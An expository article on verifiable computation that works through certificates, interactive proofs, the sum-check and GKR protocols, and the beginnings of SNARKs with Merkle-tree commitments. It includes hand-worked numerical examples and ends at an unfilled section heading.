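# General-purpose verifiable computation: proving that a result was computed correctly when it has no short certificate of its own

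## Answers that carry their own evidence and answers that do not

Verifiable computation is a field of cryptography and theoretical computer science that studies how one computer can convince another that it carried out a computation correctly, without the second computer repeating the work. This is useful when people rely on results from machines they do not control, such as a rented server or a company's server running a neural network. Two groups of researchers independently proposed the field's basic tool, the interactive proof, in 1985. The field remained mostly theoretical for more than two decades because the early protocols were far too slow to run. Working systems can now handle almost any program, though producing a proof takes much more computation than running the program itself.

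Plenty of answers need no such protocol, because a short piece of evidence is enough to check them.

### Natural certificates

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a public factoring challenge. In September 2026 Stephen Weis found its two factors, using Anthropic's AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. The run took ten days and about 30 years of processor time (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Anyone can check the result with one multiplication, without having to trust Weis, the software or Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, each 135 digits long. They end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, whose last three digits match those of RSA-896. That tests only the final three digits, but a laptop can multiply the full factors in well under a thousandth of a second.

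The two factors are a natural certificate: a short piece of evidence, specific to a problem, that makes an answer easy to check. Logical formulas offer another example. Take three variables, each true or false, and the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

All three brackets are true at once if a and c are true and b is false, which anyone can confirm by reading through the formula once. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations of true and false values. Finding one that works may be hopeless, but checking a proposed one still takes a single pass. In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of this kind.

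Some programmers build certificates in from the start. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that outputs, with each answer, a certificate that this particular answer is correct. Even a "no" can have short evidence, if someone has worked out what to look for. Kurt Mehlhorn, one of the co-authors, gives an example in his slides, *Certifying Algorithms*. The problem is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the colouring proves it. If the answer is no, there is always a closed loop with an odd number of links, and the loop proves it, since the colours would have to alternate all the way round, which is impossible when the number is odd. The standard algorithm needs only a simple modification to output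 either the colouring or the loop.

### Counts and simulations

Exactly two assignments satisfy the formula above (the other has b true and a and c false). Writing down both proves that there are at least two, but not that the remaining six combinations fail. With three variables we can try all six, but with 300 there are too many combinations to try, and the list of solutions may also be too long to write down. Nobody knows a short written certificate for counts of this kind in general.

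Suppose a long simulation starts from some initial state and applies the same complicated rule a million times. The obvious evidence for the final state is a record of all the states in between. But checking the entire record is as much work as running the program, as Walfish and Blumberg (2015) point out in *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*. Spot checks are unreliable because one wrong step can change everything after it, and if exactly one step is wrong, a reader who checks a thousand steps at random has only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

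If the simulation's rule is "multiply by 3 and keep the remainder after division by some fixed number", repeated squaring reduces a million steps to about 25 multiplications. Other rules may have shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

There is some theoretical evidence, but no proof, that counts have no short certificates in general. Seinosuke Toda showed that being able to count solutions would be enough to solve every problem in a large family called the polynomial hierarchy. Short certificates for all counts would therefore give short certificates for that whole family, including for the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Most complexity theorists doubt that such certificates exist.

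A related result came in November 2026, when AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. Theorists had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The theorem is about the permanent, a quantity defined on square tables of numbers that is at least as hard to compute as the number of satisfying assignments. No method that uses only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps, meaning a number bounded by some fixed power of the table's size. This rules out one approach to fast counting. But real programs can do more than add and multiply, and whether they can count solutions in polynomial time is still unknown (Lance Fortnow, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026).

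### Running it again

The default way to check a result without a certificate is to rerun the computation and compare the results. When this is possible, it is hard to improve on because it needs no new theory and works for any deterministic program.

Checking a result by repeating the computation fails first when the verifier is too weak. People often send work to a cloud provider because they cannot do it themselves. Walfish and Blumberg mention a graduate student who rents a hundred computers for 12 hours, for less than $200, to analyse genome data. Repeating that job on one such computer would take 50 days.

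In other cases each result would be easy enough to recompute, but there are too many of them. In *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*, Setty, Blumberg and Walfish give the example of volunteer computing, in which scientific projects send work to home computers and some of the volunteers return wrong answers. The organisers use volunteers because they lack the machines to do all the work themselves, so they cannot check every answer by recomputing it. Sometimes the verifier lacks the data. A bank's customer cannot re-run a calculation over the bank's private records, however fast the customer's computer is.

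Some substitutes take less computation, but Walfish and Blumberg object to each. Giving the same job to several machines and comparing their outputs assumes that the machines fail independently, and cloud providers tend to run the same hardware and software everywhere. Rechecking a small sample of the results works if errors are fairly common, but it would probably miss a provider that cheats once, on the result that matters. Special hardware can provide evidence of what it ran, but only to someone who trusts the hardware and its maker. All of these methods seem reasonable in the right setting, but each depends on an assumption about how things go wrong.

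### Prover and verifier

An interactive proof needs no such guess. It involves two parties. The prover runs the computation and argues for the result, and nobody has to trust it. The verifier is the weaker party that checks the argument. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a survey of the field, sets it up as follows. Both parties know a function f and an input x. The prover sends a value y and claims that y = f(x). The two exchange messages, the verifier may toss coins along the way, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. The protocol should have two properties:

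- Completeness: if y really is f(x) and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts. The formal definition allows a small probability of failure here, but most protocols do not need it.
- Soundness: if y is not f(x), the verifier accepts only with a small probability, whatever the prover does. This probability is the soundness error.

The textbook definition requires only a soundness error of at most 1/3, but repeating the protocol reduces it. If the verifier runs the protocol 81 times with fresh coin tosses and accepts only if every run succeeds, the error drops to at most 3^−81, slightly less than 2^−128. Thaler gives 2^−128 as the sort of error that cryptographic uses require.

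The words "whatever the prover does" matter most here. A disk fault, a software bug and a deliberate fraud all count as prover strategies, so the verifier does not need to predict which one will occur.

A conversation can establish some claims for which nobody knows a short written certificate. In a standard example, the prover claims that two networks of points and links, G and H, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns G into H. If they were the same, the relabelling would be a certificate, but nobody knows a short certificate of difference that works in general. The verifier can instead toss a coin in secret to pick G or H, shuffle the labels of the chosen network and ask the prover which one it started from. If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell, but if they are the same, the shuffled network contains no information about the coin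 toss and the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore survives 20 rounds with probability 2^−20, about one in a million.

This depends on both randomness and interaction. Without randomness, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, and that transcript would be a written certificate. With randomness but no interaction, the verifier can sometimes check faster, but Thaler reports a widespread belief that it can still check only problems in NP.

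With both, a verifier can check much more. Building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that the problems a polynomial-time verifier can check through an interactive proof are exactly those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting satisfying assignments is one of them. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is vastly larger than NP.

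But the theorem is of limited use for the million-step simulation, because a polynomial-time verifier could run the simulation itself. The early interactive protocols also required exponential time from an honest prover. A useful protocol has to save the verifier most of the work of re-running the computation, while requiring only moderately more work from the prover than the original computation.

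### Arithmetic with remainders

The protocols that manage this use polynomials over a finite field to check results. A field is a set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) all work, and the simplest finite fields consist of the remainders after division by a prime p. Modulo 17, for example, 2 · 3² + 4 = 22 becomes 5. Modulo 5, 3 · 2 = 6 becomes 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 2, and 4/3 = 4 · 2 = 8 becomes 3. This arithmetic needs no rounding, and every result stays below p.

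Verifiable computation relies heavily on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. The points where they agree are the roots of their difference, which is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. Each root r contributes a factor (x − r), so there are at most d roots.

Modulo 17, the polynomials x² + 3x + 1 and 2x² + 1 agree at x = 0, where both equal 1, and at x = 3, where both equal 2. They differ at the other 15 points, so someone who cannot see the formulas but can ask for both values at one random point will notice the difference with probability 15/17, or about 88%. With a prime near 2^61 in place of 17, the chance of missing the difference falls below one in 10^18.

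Thaler uses this to check whether two large files are identical. Alice and Bob each hold a file of a million characters. Alice treats her characters as the coefficients of a polynomial, picks a prime just above 10^12 and a random point r, and sends Bob r and her polynomial's value there. Bob evaluates his own polynomial at r and compares. If the files differ in even one character, the probability that he fails to notice is at most one in a million. Alice sends two 40-bit numbers instead of the seven million bits in her file. One random point is enough because a single wrong character changes the polynomial's value at nearly every point, whereas the spot check of the simulation almost always missed a single error.

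The same trick can check a computation. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test for whether a table C is the product of two n × n tables of numbers, A and B. The prover sends only C. The verifier picks a random r, forms the column x = (r, r², …, rⁿ), and compares C·x with A·(B·x). If C is wrong anywhere, the two columns match with probability at most n/p. For n = 1,000 the test takes about three million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

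### What a universal method costs and what it proves

Freivalds' test relies on the structure of matrix multiplication, and Bob could check Alice's file because he had his own copy. The verifier of an arbitrary program has no such structure to rely on and no copy to compare. The sum-check and GKR protocols, and the short proofs called SNARKs that build on such protocols, turn the whole computation into claims about polynomials. Checking those polynomials at a random point is very likely to expose even one false step.

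Checking a proof can take very little work, so the main question is how much work the prover must do. According to Thaler, naive implementations of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations. By 2015, Walfish and Blumberg reported provers that took 10 to 100 times as long as the plain computation, but only for programs with a suitably regular structure. Whether proofs are worth having for large neural networks and ordinary software depends on how much this overhead has fallen, and for which programs.

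A proof of execution establishes, in Walfish and Blumberg's wording, that "this program, when executed on this input, produces that output". Anyone can check proposed factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them, whatever software found them, but a proof of execution does not show that the program itself is right. If a climate simulation contains the wrong value for the heat capacity of water, an honest prover can still prove that it ran correctly. Likewise, a proof that a neural network produced a certain sentence does not show that the sentence is true.

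## Theorems: how sum-check and GKR check any efficient computation

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the sum-check protocol in 1990. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a polynomial's values over all 0/1 inputs add up to a claimed total. The number of assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula is such a total, and a formula with three variables is small enough to work through by hand.

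### Counting with sum-check

Take the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3).

Four of the eight combinations satisfy it. If x2 is false, x1 must be true and x3 can be either. If x2 is true, x3 must be true and x1 can be either.

To turn the formula into a polynomial, write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. This rewriting, known as arithmetization, gives

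g(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x2 + x2x3).

On 0/1 inputs, g equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so the count is the sum of g over the eight inputs. The protocol also depends on the values of g at inputs that aren't truth values, such as (5, 3, 2). All arithmetic is modulo the prime 97. The prime has to be larger than any possible count, or a count of 97 would look the same as a count of 0.

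The prover claims that the total is 4. In the first round it leaves x1 as an unknown X and adds up g over the four settings of x2 and x3. When x2 = 0, g equals X whatever x3 is, which contributes 2X. When x2 = 1, g equals x3, which contributes 0 + 1. So an honest prover sends 2X + 1. The verifier adds the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 3 = 4, which matches the claim.

That proves nothing yet, because many other lines would also fit. So the verifier picks a random number between 0 and 96, say 5, and sends it to the prover. At X = 5 the message equals 11. The verifier now has to check whether g(5, x2, x3) sums to 11 over the four settings of x2 and x3, instead of checking a sum of eight values.

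The second round does the same for x2. With x1 fixed at 5, the prover sums over x3 and sends (5 − 4X)(2 − X) = 4X² − 13X + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, which add up to the required 11. The verifier picks 3, where the polynomial equals 7.

In the last round only x3 is left, and the prover sends g(5, 3, X) = 14 − 21X. The values at 0 and 1 are 14 and −7, which add up to 7. The verifier picks 2 and gets 14 − 42 = −28, which is 69 modulo 97. It then evaluates g itself at the three challenges and gets g(5, 3, 2) = (5 + 3 − 15)(1 − 3 + 6) = −7 · 4 = −28. The two values agree, so the verifier accepts.

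The verifier evaluated g once instead of eight times, which saves little with three variables. With 300 variables, it would need 300 rounds and one evaluation instead of 2^300 evaluations. In each round, the prover sends one more number than the degree of g in that round's variable (Thaler 2013, *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*), for a total of 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 numbers in this example.

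### A prover who claims five

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 5. Its first message must be a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, which rules out the honest 2X + 1. Say it sends 3X + 1, which meets the honest line only at X = 0. If the challenge is 0, the false message leads to a true claim, and the prover can answer honestly from then on and have the false total accepted. Any of the other 96 challenges leaves the prover with another false claim. At 5, for example, its line gives 16, while the true value is 11.

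For the second round, the prover needs a polynomial of degree at most 2 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 16. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 can agree at no more than two points, so the prover can at best match the honest 4X² − 13X + 10 at two. For example, it could send 10 − 3X − X², which agrees with the honest polynomial at 0 and 2. But the challenge is 3, where the false polynomial gives −8 and the honest one gives 7. In the last round, the prover might send 14 − 36X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −8 as required, and which equals the honest 14 − 21X only at 0. The challenge is 2, so the verifier gets 14 − 72 = −58, which is 39 modulo 97. It rejects because its own evaluation of g gives 69.

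This prover had one lucky challenge in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, out of 97 each time. No other strategy can have more, because the number of lucky challenges in a round is at most the degree of that round's variable. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 4/97, or about 4.1%. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) proves a general bound of md/p for m variables of degree at most d each and a field of p elements. Here that gives 6/97, which is slightly looser than 4/97 because it treats every variable as having degree 2. Using a prime near 2^61 instead of 97 brings the error probability below 2 in 10^18.

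This argument requires the verifier to reject any message whose degree is too high, since a polynomial of degree 96 could agree with the honest one everywhere except at 0. It also requires the prover to fix each message before it sees the challenge. If the prover had known that the first challenge would be 5, it could have sent 45X + 77. The values of this line at 0 and 1 are 77 and 122, which add up to 199, or 5 modulo 97. At X = 5 it equals 302, or 11 modulo 97, which is the honest value. The prover could then have sent honest messages for the rest of the conversation and convinced the verifier that the formula has five solutions.

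So a weak verifier can check such a count, but for a formula with 300 variables the honest prover's first message is a sum of 2^299 terms. The survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* describes proof systems that need such powerful provers as limited in practice, except where the prover already knows something that the verifier does not. In a doubly-efficient proof system, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster. Sum-check can yield such a system only if the sums range over values that the prover has computed anyway.

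### From tables to polynomials

Most programs work on tables of numbers, such as an input file, a matrix or the contents of memory at some moment. Sum-check needs a polynomial, so the next step is to turn a table into one.

Give each of the table's 2^v entries a label of v binary digits. The multilinear extension of the table is the unique polynomial in v variables that has degree at most one in each variable and agrees with the table on all 0/1 inputs. For a table with the entries 5, 1, 2 and 7 at the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, it is

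5(1 − x)(1 − y) + 1(1 − x)y + 2x(1 − y) + 7xy.

Each term is an entry multiplied by a weight that equals 1 at that entry's label and 0 at the other three. At the point (3, 4) the polynomial equals 30 − 8 − 18 + 84 = 88. If the second entry were 2 instead of 1, the value at that point would be 80. The two polynomials agree only where (1 − x)y = 0, which holds at 193 of the 9,409 points modulo 97, or about 2%.

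The same is true of larger tables. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/p of all points. A multilinear polynomial in v variables has total degree at most v, so for a table of about a million entries (2^20) the fraction is at most 20/p. The one-variable polynomial that Alice used for her million-character file had degree nearly a million, so the multilinear version gives the same reliability with a prime about 50,000 times smaller.

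The verifier evaluates the extension at a random point in one pass over the table. It computes the weight for each entry, multiplies the two, and adds the product to a running total, so it needs to store only the point and the total. With more memory, it can build up the weights step by step and finish in time proportional to the length of the table.

### One sum-check for a matrix product

If D is the product of two n × n matrices A and B, then each entry D[i, j] is the sum of A[i, k] · B[k, j] over all k. Thaler uses the fact that this rule carries over to the multilinear extensions, which I will write as Ã, B̃ and D̃:

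D̃(x, y) = the sum of Ã(x, k) · B̃(k, y) over all 0/1 labels k.

This holds at every point (x, y), including points that are not labels. Both sides have degree at most one in each variable of x and y, and they agree on all the labels. Since only one multilinear polynomial fits a given table, they are the same polynomial.

In a 2 × 2 example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product D has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The extensions are Ã(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k, B̃(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y and D̃(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy. The prover sends D. The verifier picks a random point, say (2, 3), and computes D̃(2, 3) = 100 from the matrix it received. It then has to check whether Ã(2, k) · B̃(k, 3), summed over k = 0 and k = 1, is also 100.

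A sum-check with a single round settles this. The prover sends (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 2X² + 18X + 40, and the verifier confirms that 40 + 60 = 100. It picks X = 4, where the polynomial equals 144, and compares this with Ã(2, 4) · B̃(4, 3) = 9 · 16 = 144, which it works out from A and B. (Modulo 97 these numbers would be 3 and 47, but the checks come out the same.)

For 4096 × 4096 matrices, k has 12 binary digits, so the sum-check takes 12 rounds of three numbers each. The verifier must still read A, B and D, which together contain about 50 million numbers, but it needs only a few multiplications for each. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes about 7 × 10^10 multiplications. A wrong product can pass if the choice of (x, y) misses the difference or if the sum-check itself fails to catch it. With a prime near 2^61, the total probability of this is at most about 2 in 10^17.

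The prover can compute D by any method, and its extra work grows only as n². In Thaler's tests with 2048 × 2048 matrices, the ordinary multiplication took 18 seconds and the proof added 0.13 seconds.

### Hidden intermediate results

Freivalds' test also checks a single matrix product, but its verifier needs the whole product, while the sum-check verifier needs the value of D̃ at only one point. This difference matters mainly when D is an intermediate result rather than the final answer.

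Suppose the prover raises a 4096 × 4096 matrix A to the power 1,024 by squaring it ten times. To use Freivalds' test at every step, the verifier would have to receive the nine intermediate matrices, about 150 million numbers. With sum-check, the prover doesn't send any of these matrices. The verifier starts from a claim about one value of the extension of A^1024. The sum-check reduces it to claims about two values of the extension of A^512, both supplied by the prover. A short extra step, described below, merges the two claims into one. The next sum-check reduces that claim to claims about A^256, and the process repeats until the claims are about A, which the verifier has.

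The saving is larger when the desired answer is small. Thaler gives the example of a network's diameter, the number of steps between its two most distant points, which one can find by repeated matrix multiplication. For a network with a million points, the prover and verifier exchange only kilobytes in total, while sending even one of the matrices would take terabytes.

A neural network, too, consists largely of matrix products whose results are inputs to the next step. Provers for language models still use sum-check for this reason, including the one that *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes. But a neural network also contains other steps, and an ordinary program may contain no matrix products.

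### GKR, layer by layer

The GKR protocol, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum presented in 2008, extends the same approach to arithmetic circuits. An arithmetic circuit is a computation broken into gates, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. The gates form layers, with the inputs at the bottom and the outputs at the top, and every gate takes its two numbers from the layer directly below. A circuit has no loops, so a program's loop that runs a thousand times becomes a thousand copies of its body. Any program with a fixed limit on its running time can be written as a circuit, because a computer's memory consists of bits and arithmetic on 0 and 1 can imitate any operation on bits.

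A small circuit shows how the protocol works. The inputs are 3, 2, 5 and 4. The middle layer multiplies 3 by 2 and 5 by 4, giving 6 and 20, and the top gate adds these to give 26.

The prover claims that the output is 26. The extension of the middle layer is W̃(x) = 6 + 14x, and the output should be W̃(0) + W̃(1), so the prover sends 6 + 14X. The verifier confirms that 6 + 20 = 26 and picks a random challenge, say 4. The claim about the output has become the claim that W̃(4) = 62. The verifier cannot check this directly because it has not computed the middle layer.

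It does know how the middle layer depends on the inputs. The extension of the inputs is Ṽ(x, y) = 3 + 2x − y, and middle gate number p multiplies Ṽ(p, 0) by Ṽ(p, 1). The value W̃(4) combines the two middle gates with the multilinear weights 1 − 4 = −3 and 4, and indeed −3 · 6 + 4 · 20 = 62. The polynomial 7p − 3 gives these weights at p = 0 and p = 1, so W̃(4) is the sum of

(7p − 3) · Ṽ(p, 0) · Ṽ(p, 1)

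over p = 0 and p = 1, and the two parties can run another sum-check. The prover sends 28X³ + 58X² + 12X − 18. The values at 0 and 1 are −18 and 80, which add up to 62. The verifier picks X = 2, where the polynomial equals 462. To confirm this it needs Ṽ(2, 0) and Ṽ(2, 1), which the prover says are 7 and 6. Since 7 · 2 − 3 = 11 and 11 · 7 · 6 = 462, everything fits, provided that the values 7 and 6 are correct.

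The verifier now has two claims about the layer below. Running a separate sum-check for each would double the number of claims at every layer, to more than a million after 20 layers, so the protocol merges them. The points (2, 0) and (2, 1) lie on the line (2, t). The prover sends the values of Ṽ along this line as a polynomial in t, here 7 − t. The verifier checks that it equals 7 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 1, then picks a random t, say 9. That leaves one claim, Ṽ(2, 9) = −2. If either of the two original values was false, the polynomial is also false and differs from the true one at nearly every t.

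In this circuit the layer below is the input layer, so the verifier computes 3 + 4 − 9 = −2 itself and accepts. In a deeper circuit, the next layer's sum-check would start from the merged claim.

*Libra*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, merges the two claims differently, using a method it credits to Chiesa and colleagues. The verifier picks two random numbers, multiplies each claim by one of them, and adds the results. The next sum-check checks this total, so the prover does not need to send a polynomial along a line.

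The wiring of the small circuit was simple: gate p takes its inputs from positions (p, 0) and (p, 1). For other circuits, the protocol describes the wiring of each layer with two tables. One of them, add(z, x, y), contains a 1 if gate z adds the values of gates x and y in the layer below, and a 0 otherwise. The other, mult(z, x, y), does the same for multiplication. If Ũ is the extension of a layer and Ṽ the extension of the layer below it, then Ũ(z) is the sum over all labels x and y of

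add(z, x, y) · (Ṽ(x) + Ṽ(y)) + mult(z, x, y) · Ṽ(x) · Ṽ(y),

where add and mult now stand for the multilinear extensions of the two tables. This is the sum that the prover and the verifier check at each layer. At the end of the sum-check, the verifier needs one value each of add and mult, which depend only on the wiring, and two values of Ṽ, which the prover supplies.

If each layer has 2^20 gates, the labels x and y have 20 binary digits each, so a layer takes 40 rounds. The polynomial has degree 2 in each variable, so these rounds add at most 80/p to the error, and merging along a line adds at most 20/p. A circuit of 100 layers, or about 100 million gates, therefore takes 4,000 rounds and has an error of at most 10,000/p. With a prime p near 2^61, this bound is about 4 in 10^15.

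### What the 2008 theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns yes-or-no problems that a family of circuits can solve, with one circuit for each input length n. The circuits have size S (the number of gates) and depth d (the number of layers), and they must be log-space uniform. This means that a program whose memory grows only with the logarithm of S can write out the circuit. For every such problem there is an interactive proof in which:

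- the honest prover runs in time polynomial in S;
- the verifier runs in time n · poly(d, log S), meaning the input length times some polynomial in d and log S, and needs memory proportional to log S;
- the two parties exchange a number of bits proportional to d, times some power of log S;
- the verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2, which repetition can reduce as far as one likes.

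The theorem does not rely on any unproved assumption, and the bound on false claims holds against provers with unlimited computing power. Earlier interactive proofs also had both properties, but their provers did not run in polynomial time, even for easy problems.

The factor n in the verifier's running time comes mainly from the last step, where the verifier evaluates the extension of the input. If it could get this one value from a trusted source, it would run in time poly(d, log S) without reading the input.

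Uniformity matters because the verifier needs values of add and mult at each layer, and reading the whole circuit to compute them would take about as long as running it. For problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, Goldwasser and colleagues construct circuits so regular that the verifier can compute these values quickly from a formula. For other log-space uniform circuits, the verifier asks the prover for the values. Computing them also takes little memory, so the prover can prove each one using the version of the protocol for low-memory problems.

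How much time the verifier saves depends on the circuit's depth d. If d grows only like a power of log n, as it does for problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel, the verifier's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. But a general polynomial-time program may have to do its steps one after another, and its circuit's depth can then be about as large as the program's running time. The theorem still gives an interactive proof with a polynomial-time prover for every such program, but it guarantees that the verifier saves memory, not necessarily time.

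### Making the prover linear

A polynomial-time prover may still be far too slow. In the original version of GKR, the sum for each layer also runs over the labels z of the layer's own gates. With 2^20 gates in each of two neighbouring layers, the sum has 2^60 (about 10^18) terms, and a prover that went through them one by one would take time proportional to S³.

Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler noticed that nearly all of these terms are zero, since each gate has just one pair of inputs. Their prover goes through only the actual gates in each round, which takes time proportional to S log S. For circuits with a few million gates, the logarithmic factor is still well over ten.

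Thaler removed the logarithm for circuits with sufficiently regular wiring. In the small circuit above, the sum ran over the gate number p alone, because p determines both inputs. For a sum like this, the prover can reuse its work by keeping a table of values. When the verifier sends a challenge r, the prover replaces each pair of entries a and b whose labels differ only in the current variable with the single entry (1 − r)a + rb. The table halves in each round, so a table of 2^20 entries requires fewer than 2^21 such steps in total. In the S log S method, the list of nonzero terms may not shrink from one round to the next.

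Xie and colleagues achieved linear prover time for every layered circuit, however irregular. They split each layer's sum-check into two halves, one for the variables in x and one for those in y. Before the first half, the prover makes one pass over the gates to gather everything that depends on y into a table indexed by x. This takes one step per gate, because each gate contributes to a single entry. The prover can then run the rounds for x on tables that halve in size each round. Once x is fixed, the prover makes another pass over the gates to produce a table indexed by y and repeats the procedure. The total time is proportional to S, as is the time to evaluate the circuit without any proof, so only the constant factor can be improved.

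### What the theorems leave open

The verifier needs an exact description of the circuit it is checking, short enough to be useful. The theorem covers log-space uniform circuits. If a circuit has no regular structure, the verifier has to read all of it, but it can do this before the input arrives and keep only the few values of add and mult that it will need. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that it can use these values only once. The likely reason is that the values belong to challenges the verifier has already revealed, and a prover that knows the challenges can cheat as the dishonest prover did above with 45X + 77.

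One way around this is to run the same circuit on many inputs, as when a company applies one procedure to every record in a database. Thaler gives a version of GKR for this case in which the verifier needs to read only one copy of the circuit. Either way, the circuit must contain every step of the computation, so GKR can't check computations such as a program that stops to ask a person for advice.

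Long sequential computations are a problem for GKR because their circuits are deep. The million-step simulation from the previous section needs at least a million layers. If its state consists of 2^20 numbers, each layer takes 40 rounds, so the protocol takes at least 40 million. At a tenth of a second per exchange over the internet, that would take 46 days. Replacing the verifier's challenges with hashes avoids the waiting, but the proof still contains all the prover's messages. The verifier would still do much less computing than it takes to run the simulation, which needs 10^12 gates or more. If the state consists of only ten numbers, checking the proof would probably take longer than running the simulation again. GKR works best for wide, shallow circuits, in which many gates share each layer's 40 or so rounds.

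The theorems also give no constants, so "linear time" could mean twice as slow as running the circuit or a thousand times as slow. In Thaler's experiments, the general prover for regular circuits was less than ten times slower than a program that evaluates the same circuit. But the circuit may itself be much slower than the program it replaces. In the experiment with 2048 × 2048 matrices, ordinary multiplication took 18 seconds with normal integers and 74 seconds with arithmetic modulo a prime.

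Steps other than addition and multiplication can require far more work. A processor can test whether a number is zero in a single instruction. A circuit modulo p can do it by raising the number to the power p − 1, which gives 0 for zero and 1 for everything else. For the prime 2^61 − 1 that Thaler used, this takes about 120 multiplications, spread over some 60 layers. Programs full of comparisons and branches, or neural networks that set negative values to zero, would repeatedly require similar extra work unless the prover had a more efficient way to handle such steps.

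Finally, the verifier needs the input in order to evaluate its extension. Providing it is impossible if the input includes a company's secret model weights, and inconvenient if the input is very large. Sum-check also doesn't provide secrecy, since the prover's messages reveal sums of the values in the computation. ZKProof (2020) adds that when a claim has a certificate, sum-check alone cannot make the proof much shorter than the certificate, and that there is strong evidence that no interactive proof can. Researchers get past these limits by combining sum-check with cryptographic commitments, which let a prover fix its data in advance without sending them, but soundness then holds only against provers with limited computing power.

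## Theorems: turning the conversation into a short proof file

A SNARK, or "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", is a proof in a single short message that anyone can check later without talking to the prover. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. In most SNARKs, the prover rewrites the computation as equations between polynomials, commits to all the intermediate values, and runs an interactive protocol such as sum-check on the committed values. It takes its challenges from a hash function instead of a verifier, so it can produce the whole conversation alone and save it as a file.

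### Supplying the intermediate values

GKR checks a circuit layer by layer because its verifier never sees the intermediate values. If the prover supplies these values in a table, one protocol can check every step at once.

Take a simulation that starts from 2 and repeatedly squares the number and adds 1, modulo 97. Its first four states are 2, 5, 26 and 95. A table of these states is correct if it starts with 2 and if each later entry, minus the square of the previous entry, minus 1, is zero modulo 97. This gives three expressions to check. The verifier gives each one a random weight, and the prover uses sum-check to show that the weighted total is zero. Without the weights, errors of 3 and −3 would cancel. This method is called a zerocheck, and Solberg uses it in the Sable prover for language models. The weights are the multilinear weights at one random point, so 20 random numbers are enough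 for a million expressions.

The number of rounds now depends on the length of the table rather than the depth of the circuit. The million-step simulation with 2^20 numbers in its state fills a table of about 2^40 entries. Each entry's label has 40 binary digits, so a sum-check over the table takes 40 rounds, compared with 40 million for GKR.

Extra values from the prover also reduce the number of multiplications some steps need. Testing whether x is zero took about 120 multiplications in a circuit modulo 2^61 − 1. Instead, the prover can supply the result of the test, b, and a second number, y, which must satisfy x·b = 0 and x·y = 1 − b. If x is zero, the second equation forces b to be 1. If x isn't zero, the first equation forces b to be 0, and the prover satisfies the second with y = 1/x.

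But reading the whole table would save the verifier nothing, so the prover has to fix it without sending it.

### Merkle trees and the first short proofs

A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A Merkle tree uses such a function to commit to a table. For the entries 5, 1, 2 and 7, the prover hashes 5 and 1 together, hashes 2 and 7 together, and then hashes the two results to get the root, which it sends to the verifier. To open the third entry later, it sends the 2, its neighbour 7 and the hash of 5 and 1. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the one it received. A prover that could open the same entry as both 2 and 3 would have found two inputs with the same hash. With a 256-bit hash, the root of a table of 2^40 entries is still only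 32 bytes long, and opening one entry takes about 1.3 kilobytes.

Joe Kilian used Merkle trees in 1992 to build the first succinct argument. He started from probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written so redundantly that errors show up almost everywhere, and a verifier who reads a few random symbols will probably notice a false claim. These proofs are too long to send, so Kilian's prover sends only the root of a Merkle tree over the proof, the verifier names the positions to read, and the prover opens them. In 1994 Silvio Micali removed the interaction by having the prover compute the positions as a hash of the root. The root and the opened symbols then form a proof that anyone can check.

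Probabilistically checkable proofs short enough for this purpose are complicated, and Thaler says they are still impractical. Later systems apply Kilian's commitment and Micali's hashing to interactive protocols about polynomials instead.

### Committing to a polynomial

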